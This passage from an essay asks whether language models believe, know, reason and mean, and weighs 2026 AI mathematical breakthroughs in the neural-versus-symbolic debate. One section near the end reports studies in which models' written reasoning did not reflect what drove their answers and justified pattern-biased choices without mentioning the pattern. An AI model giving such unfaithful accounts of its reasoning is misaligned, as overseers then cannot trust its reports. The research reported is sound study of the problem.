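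Another remedy, from Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, is to train models on the same text forwards and backwards, without reversing the names. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, instead added seemingly uninformative statements, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". This raised the success rate on reversals of a model with a billion weights from almost zero to about 50%, without showing it any reversed facts. They also prove that such statements can solve the problem in a one-layer transformer, assuming the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites. So left-to-right prediction does not make the failure inevitable.

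The 2026 experiments by these two groups used models with at most 4 billion weights, so they don't show how often the strongest current models fail. The training text for those models presumably includes most famous facts in both orders, which hides the problem. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because many facts appear only rarely.

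### Belief, and what knowledge adds

Whether GPT-4 believed that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother depends partly on the theory of belief.

| Theory | What it takes to believe something | GPT-4 and Cruise's mother |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | An inner state with that content, which guides reasoning and action | Unclear without knowing which states produce its answers |
| Dispositional | A tendency to speak and act as if it were true | Partly, because it answers one question and not the other |
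| Interpretational | The belief is part of the best overall interpretation of what the system does | Yes, if crediting it with the belief explains its answers better than a narrower description does |

Ramsey and colleagues' argument threatens beliefs mainly if the representational theory of belief is true. A dispositionalist doesn't need a separate part of the network for each belief, and can say that Ramsey and colleagues' first network believes, in a very thin sense, that dogs have fur. The sense is thin because the network can only give a number for a sentence, whereas a person with this belief might also act on it, for example by buying a lint roller.

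For an interpretationist such as Daniel Dennett, the reversal failure counts against crediting GPT-4 with the full belief that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother, because anyone who did so would wrongly predict its answer about Pfeiffer's son. A better description is that GPT-4 can recall Cruise's mother when asked about Cruise. We describe people in a similar way when they recognise a name but can't produce it.

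Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for deciding whether an internal state of a language model is like a belief. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the model's activity that seems to mark statements the model takes to be true. It should mostly mark true statements on subjects the model knows about (accuracy), and it shouldn't mark both a statement and its denial (coherence). It should work across different subjects, such as film stars and chemistry (uniformity). Changing the state should also change what the model goes on to say (use), which researchers can check by causal intervention.

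A model might pass this test for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" but be unable to answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" The statement supplies both names, so the model only has to recognise the fact, whereas the question requires it to recall one of them. Researchers should therefore test both recognition and recall before they credit a model with the belief.

Belief can't require perfect coherence, since people have beliefs and their probabilities are often incoherent. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that any system that works by predicting the next word is bound to give incoherent probabilities when someone asks it for forecasts. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one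 bet will win, so the model is certain to lose 10 cents. This rules out ideal rationality but not belief. It would be more useful to know how large the incoherence is and whether the model corrects it when someone points it out.

Chalmers has set a broader goal, which he calls propositional interpretability. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) explains this as understanding an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, and not only the concepts it uses. For instance, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge may show that a model is processing something about the bridge, but not whether the model believes the bridge is red. Chalmers's ideal is a running log of a system's attitudes. This log would have to distinguish what a model believes from what it is only considering or what a character in its story believes,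 which a list of active concepts can't do.

To count as knowledge, a belief must be true, as GPT-4's answer about Cruise's mother is, and not just by luck. Reliabilists hold that a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. GPT-4 identified celebrities' parents correctly 79% of the time, which is not very impressive, but it may have been much more reliable for the most famous actors, and it isn't obvious which rate should count. Other philosophers require that the believer be able to justify the belief. GPT-4 can't identify the text it learned the fact from, but most people can't remember where they learned that Paris is in France either.

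Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, define knowledge as true information with adequate support. They compare what a user could conclude from a model's output with what an ideally well-informed person could conclude from reliable texts. The model is sound on a question h if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that the first set of conclusions lies entirely within the second. Anything outside the second set is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. If a model has no information about a woman and guesses that her name is Mary, the answer may be correct but it isn't knowledge. Conversely, a model that repeats an error from an otherwise reliable encyclopaedia says something false without hallucinating.

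A lucky guess fails the test because the first set includes everything the model might say in reply. But the test is too strict if taken literally. A model that samples its words at random gives almost any answer some small probability, so nearly every reply would count as unsound. A practical version would depend on how probable the unsupported answers are.

### Reasoning or association

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT is not a thinker because thinkers are by nature rational. Gottlieb and colleagues state the argument as follows:

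1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

Here a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct only if its premises entail or support its conclusion. The case for step 2 is that a model's evidence is about words. The model might infer from the fact that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is" that Paris is the capital of France. That would confuse a fact about a word with a fact about a city. If its conclusions are also about words, its inferences may be correct, but it isn't thinking about the world.

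Step 2 is too quick, because a system's premises need not be about the source of its evidence. Everything you see reaches you as a pattern of light on your retinas, but your belief that there is a chair in front of you is about the chair, and you don't normally infer it from a belief about your retinas. Similarly, a model could use statistics about words to form an internal state about Paris. Whether the state is about Paris depends on how the model uses it, which we can't determine from the kind of data the model trained on.

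Gottlieb and colleagues reject step 1, arguing that a model that reasoned badly would still be reasoning. A maths teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. This doesn't fully answer Stoljar and Zhang, who had in mind a system that never responds correctly to its evidence. We recognise the student's mistake as a failed inference partly because she gets others right. If a system got none right, we would have little reason to say that it was inferring anything. But this is no reason to deny that current language models reason, since they draw correct conclusions on many behavioural tests.

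Gottlieb and colleagues go on to argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and get sick. The smell may nauseate you from then on, even if you learn that someone had poisoned the fish and that lutefisk is harmless, because reasons don't remove the association. It can fade if you repeatedly smell lutefisk without getting sick (extinction), or change if you come to link the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). Gottlieb and colleagues propose that a mental transition is probably associative if only these two methods can directly change it. They then classify the ways of changing a language model's behaviour.

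| Method | How they classify it |
|---|---|
| More training on text | Extinction. A model that always continues "sleep" with "furiously" stops after training on enough text in which other words follow. |
| Training on human ratings | Counterconditioning. Low ratings teach the model to stop replying "that's a stupid question". |
| Changing a setting, such as how random its output is | An indirect change, like stimulating a brain with electrodes |
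| Chatting with it | Neither kind of conditioning, but not a way of giving it reasons either |

Conversation is the hardest case for their view. If you tell a model that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7, it can work out that 4 gives 9. They grant that this doesn't much resemble associative learning. But they argue that a consideration can be someone's reason for doing something only if that person believes it. They place a model's beliefs in its weights, which don't change during a conversation, so they conclude that nothing you tell the model can become one of its reasons.

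This requirement for what counts as a reason is too strict. A person with severe amnesia can reason from something you have just told her, even if she will forget it within five minutes. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count brief judgments as thoughts, as well as lasting beliefs. A transformer can use its states for earlier tokens throughout a conversation, and some of these states function as a premise should. For instance, when researchers swapped the states that linked names to attributes, the models changed their answers about who had which attribute.

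Their view fits what models learn in training much better. The reversal experiments tested the same kind of fact in the prompt and in training. Models could use a fact from the prompt in both directions, as one should be able to use a premise, but they could often use a fact from training only in the direction in which the text stated it. Associations can be lopsided in the same way, as when "mango" makes people think of fruit more readily than "fruit" makes them think of mangoes. So a model might reason from its prompt while recalling much of the material from long-term memory by association.

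Philosophers disagree about what separates inference from association. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue that inference requires language-like states and a built-in rule that responds to their form. Paul Boghossian argues that a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it. Cameron Buckner rejects a sharp boundary between inference and association. He describes lions that normally avoid giraffes because giraffes can kick, but have learned to attack giraffes that get stuck in a sandy riverbed. He counts this as inference, although the lions compare situations rather than follow a formal rule.

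By Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, experiments on a model's internal states can provide evidence about whether it reasons. Gottlieb and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that transformers do not bind variables, but the later discovery of binding identifiers and symbol abstraction heads counts against that as a general claim. Gottlieb and colleagues rightly add that structured states are not enough for reasoning, because a system could move between them by association. The structure has to cause the transition, and the swaps between ABA and ABB prompts are evidence that it sometimes does.

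A similar experiment could address the question about Clouseau. Suppose a model's prompt describes the butler, the hotel and the train, and the model concludes that the butler is lying. We could replace its state for "the train is out of service" with one for "the train is running". If the model still reaches that conclusion, it may have relied on the hotel from the start, or it may have switched to the hotel when we removed the train. We could distinguish these possibilities by keeping the states that carry information about the hotel as they were in the original run, which would prevent the switch. Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask which premise a network like theirs had used. The question does make sense for premises in a language model's prompt, although the answer could still be that both contributed a little.

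A simple training objective does not show that a model only learns associations, and Keller and Eisenmann make the same argument. For example, predicting the next word of a detective story well could require working out who is lying.

### Whether a model's words mean anything

Someone could accept all this and still deny that a model's words mean anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words need a speaker's intentions to have literal meaning, and that language models don't have the right intentions.

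The sentence "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the animal and says the sentence, but everyone else can see what the object is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to think it meant a cricket bat.

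They extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous. Sounds and marks have meaning only by convention, and conventions differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada, so the speaker's intention has to determine which convention applies. In their view, a language model has no such intention, partly because it learns only from text and has no information about the things that words refer to. The point about text no longer applies to every model, since many of the strongest can also process images, audio or video.

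Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* gives a more optimistic account based on Saul Kripke's theory of names. On this theory, someone who has heard only the false story that Einstein invented the atomic bomb can still refer to him, because she borrows the name from people who already use it for him. Koch argues that a language model can borrow names in a similar way. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies that Koch misunderstands how models use text from the internet, and that "no referring intention is present" when ChatGPT produces a name. The dispute is partly about whether borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do or only the right causal connection to their use.

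Another reply is that chatbots' words can have meaning even if chatbots have no communicative intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that there are strong reasons to deny that chatbots have such intentions, since their training rewards suitable replies rather than successful communication. But it points out that requiring these intentions sets a very high bar for meaningful language. If chatbots' words have meaning without them, that meaning must come from something else, such as the conventions of the language they write in.

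A model's internal state might show which kind of bat its sentence is about, even though conventions alone can't. Keller and Eisenmann describe how a model's vector for "bat" may at first include features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. Researchers could switch this state and check whether the model goes on to write about wings or innings. Such a state would partly play the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye give to Sita's intention. They could answer that the state only separates two patterns of words, and that nothing connects either pattern to actual bats.

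Floridi and colleagues think that models get around this problem without solving it, because they reuse the writing of people who have already connected their words to the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that we can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output. A thermometer reading can give us knowledge too, although the thermometer knows nothing about the weather.

Even if a model's outputs had no meaning, the model could still have knowledge, just as a person who talks nonsense in her sleep may know a great deal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise about intentions is a stronger challenge to the claim that models have knowledge, because they deny that models have the attitudes needed for meaning, and these might include beliefs. But this denial is a premise of their argument, so it needs separate evidence before it can be used to show that models have no beliefs.

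## What mathematical research by AI systems shows

Mathematicians can write a proof so that every step applies a rule to a string of symbols. They may derive "A" from "A and B", whatever A and B are about, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine does. This makes mathematics the hardest subject for connectionists to explain. In 2026, neural networks helped settle many open mathematical problems, and both sides of the dispute have taken this as support for their view.

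### Checking a proof and finding one

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel accepts every step, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of how anyone found the proof, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

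Checking of this kind is pure symbol manipulation, but finding a proof also requires picking out promising moves, and the rules determine only which moves are legal. If a proof has 20 steps and the rules allow ten moves at each step, a checker inspects 20 moves, while a program that tried moves blindly could face 10²⁰ sequences. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* quotes the mathematician Paul Cohen, who recommended "all the intuitive and informal methods of reasoning at one's disposal" for choosing among them. So a connectionist can accept that a finished proof is a symbolic object and still deny that a symbol system found it.

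### Two years at the Olympiad

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested a system that worked in Lean on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. A language model then guided a search through a tree of possible proof steps. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes this combination of language model and tree search as typical of early neural provers. The system performed at silver-medal level. Gary Marcus took this success as support for hybrids of networks and symbols in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024).

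A year later, several language models reached gold-medal level. DeepMind's entry reasoned entirely in ordinary language. In the 2026 essay, the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen concludes that performance improved because DeepMind removed the strict symbolic structure.

That is too strong, because the model was also a year newer and the problems were different. Entrants using Lean also succeeded in 2025. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that some entrants still submitted answers in Lean, including the start-up Harmonic, which posted formal proofs for five problems. The 2025 results do show that a model can solve Olympiad problems without working in a formal language.

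### Dots on a plane

Suppose you place *n* points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly distance 1 apart. A large square grid with a spacing of 1 gives about 2*n* pairs. A spacing of 1/5 gives about 6*n*, because two points three steps apart in one direction and four in the other are now also at distance 1. In 1946, Paul Erdős chose a spacing that gives even more pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, he conjectured that the number of pairs would grow no faster than *n*^(1+o(1)), where the o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

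In May 2026, a model at OpenAI (2026) proved Erdős wrong. For infinitely many values of *n*, it found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's construction uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they applied to dots in a plane.

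OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built software around it to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's written reasoning, but did not say whether the model could run code while it worked.

### Hundreds of results at once

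In October, OpenAI published many more results from another unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results. Of these, 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Only 78 are counterexamples, so the model did more than search for single cases that disprove general claims. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

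The model attempted about 4,000 problems (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026), so it produced a result for about 9% of them and a full solution for about 6%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results, which shows how OpenAI checked those proofs but not whether the model used Lean to find them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, the count of primes up to a given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper.

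*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code exactly matched the hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers then accepted the proof.

Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he combined two ideas in a simpler setting and guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he credits it with the decisive step, which imitates a technique from an easier version of the problem by linking a very long chain of constructions.

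This is a description of analogy, which nobody would guess from the Lean code. But Lean was almost certainly used for more than checking the final version. An author would need an error rate of no more than about one line in 25 million to have an even chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake, and no language model is known to be nearly that accurate. Claude, or the software around it, must have written drafts, used Lean to find out which ones failed, and tried again.

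Hardly anyone can yet follow the proof. According to Maier, even Alpöge could not explain it from end to end when he released it, and a prose version had passed 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide, reduces the argument to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not prove them.

### Lampinen: symbols are tools

Lampinen thinks these results bear out an account of reasoning that connectionists published in 1986. On this account, people are good at seeing patterns but not naturally good at logic, so they write things down. Few people can see the answer to 47 × 36, but on paper they can break the problem into smaller ones, such as 7 × 6, whose answers they can see. The marks on the paper form a real symbol system, perhaps the main one people use. With practice, people learn to do some of the steps in their heads,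 though never quite reliably, and experts learn to see which step is worth taking.

If this is right, a model that writes equations, runs a program or submits a proof to Lean is in the same position as a mathematician with the same tools. Lampinen argues that these tools are irrelevant to the old dispute about cognition, because the proof is driven by the ability to see a path to the solution, which is not a classical symbol system.

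Lampinen draws some of his evidence from mathematicians' mistakes. The Jacobian conjecture, which a language model refuted in 2026, was notorious for its many flawed proofs. Lampinen finds such errors surprising if people reason with a built-in symbol system. They seem less surprising given that mathematicians skip steps and have limited memories. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained people's trouble with nested sentences in the same way.

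His point about choosing steps is stronger, but defenders of symbols can also answer that a program can choose steps by symbolic rules of thumb. In 1996, William McCune's theorem prover EQP, which contained no neural network, proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open for about 60 years. So finding a new proof does not always require a neural network. But programs like EQP never had breadth. They worked best on problems that could be stated in a few short equations, and none could have produced an idea from a distant part of number theory when given Erdős's question.

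A more serious difficulty for Lampinen is that even to read an equation on paper, the reader has to bind variables internally, treating the *x* in one line as the same *x* in the next. The attention heads that handle ABA and ABB patterns do something like this. Lampinen allows for this by saying that networks internalise approximations of symbol systems. The remaining disagreement is about how good those approximations are and how much the networks rely on them, and a list of solved problems isn't enough to settle either question.

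### Marcus: the tools make it a hybrid

In an older essay in Noema, Marcus calls any system that uses both symbols and neural networks a hybrid, even if the network had to learn to use the symbols. By this definition, a language model becomes part of a hybrid whenever it runs code or submits a proof to Lean. A model inside agent software, an ordinary program that tracks tasks and calls the model when needed, is also part of a hybrid. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that the makers of these two 2025 models had moved towards hybrids without admitting it. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call such designs the most promising route to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

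Marcus responded to the Riemann proof two days after its release, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). He calls the result amazing but doubts that AI could have produced it alone. He writes that the AI needed Alpöge's guidance and depended heavily on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable, and few of their answers can be formally verified. He likens the achievement to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not carry over to much else.

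The length of the proof supports Marcus's view that Lean was important in this case. He goes too far when he calls Lean a solving system. It can fill in routine steps, but there is no sign that it suggested the chain of constructions. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that people use for many kinds of work.

The unit distance proof fits his account less well, because people could check it without Lean and OpenAI reports no symbolic machinery around the model. But OpenAI doesn't rule out such machinery either. Marcus raised the same problem with the October results in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), objecting that nobody outside the company knew the procedure, the training or the failure rate, or whether the model had gone back and forth with Lean. The number of attempted problems gives some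 indication of the failure rate, but his other objections still apply.

Lampinen and Marcus agree that symbolic tools are useful but disagree about what counts as the system. Marcus includes the network's tools, which makes sense for an engineer who wants to build something reliable. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory was about representations inside the mind, so a proof checker outside the network, such as Lean, is not evidence for it. If a network needs Lean to catch its errors, that is some evidence that the network does not itself implement an exact symbol system.

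### The model's own notes

Even without tools, current models write long notes before they answer. These notes are symbolic in that they meet several of Newell and Simon's conditions for a symbol system. The tokens are discrete and reusable, the model can combine them into any number of expressions, and what it has written affects what it writes next. But the process that produces each new line may or may not be symbolic. The network might go from "*x* + 3 = 7" to "*x* = 4" by a rule that works for any numbers, or by similarity to the algebra in its training text.

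The notes are likely to matter in a long proof because information in a standard transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones. A result that forms in the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A calculation with more steps than the network has layers therefore has to pass through the text.

A model's written reasoning may not determine its answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake before it answered. The answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots gave no benefit, so the model was not just benefiting from extra time to compute. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it that almost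 never mentioned the pattern.

Those models were much weaker than the ones that now prove theorems, and multiple-choice questions often need no written working. OpenAI has not released enough for anyone to run the same tests on the October results. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of them, and Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries reasoning traces.

A formal proof doesn't show that the written argument accompanying it is correct. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) describes how Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. The formal proof can still establish the theorem in such a case, but the written proof is poor evidence of how the model, or anyone else, would reach it.

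A controlled test by Lixing Li at Oxford bears more directly on whether the steps follow rules. Li took a set of beginners' exercises in Lean about the natural numbers and renamed everything in them without changing the logic, so that a model could no longer recognise a familiar theorem by its name. General models did worse on the renamed exercises, whereas models trained to reason at length kept their accuracy but took longer. The reasoning models' success evidently didn't depend on the familiar names, but the names did help them work faster, as they surely would help a person. A conventional program would have taken the same time either way.

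### Taking the system apart

Nobody repeated the Riemann project without Lean or with a less gifted mathematician. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but extra computing could go into longer notes, more attempts or more tool use. Field results like these establish that a network, with whatever help it had, can reach a result that had eluded people for decades. They don't show which part of the system to credit, because they have no control condition.

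Experimenters could find out by changing one thing at a time.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The same model with and without code execution and Lean | How much its success depends on outside symbol systems |
| Lean checks only the final proof, or reports errors throughout | Whether Lean helps to find proofs as well as certify them |
| A conventional theorem prover with the same library and computing budget, but no network | What the network adds |
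| The same written reasoning, with one step altered | Whether the later steps depend on what the earlier ones say |
| The same training with and without formal proofs and rewards from checkers | Whether the ability depends on practice with symbol systems |

In the first comparison, the model should have the same computing budget with and without tools, the problems should have no published solutions, and the experimenters should count every attempt. Graders should score a proof's main idea separately from its mistakes. If Lampinen is right, a model without tools should keep most of its good ideas but make more mistakes. If it also stopped finding good ideas, that would favour Marcus, because the tools would be contributing to the work that Lampinen assigns to intuition.

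In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a small comparison from Tufts University in which a hybrid with a symbolic planner did better on the Tower of Hanoi than a network alone. But a puzzle with a known procedure is the ideal case for a planner, and the two systems differed in other ways too.

The comparison of training methods would be the hardest to run. Developers could train a model without Lean proofs or rewards from checkers, but it would still learn from the equations and programs in ordinary text.
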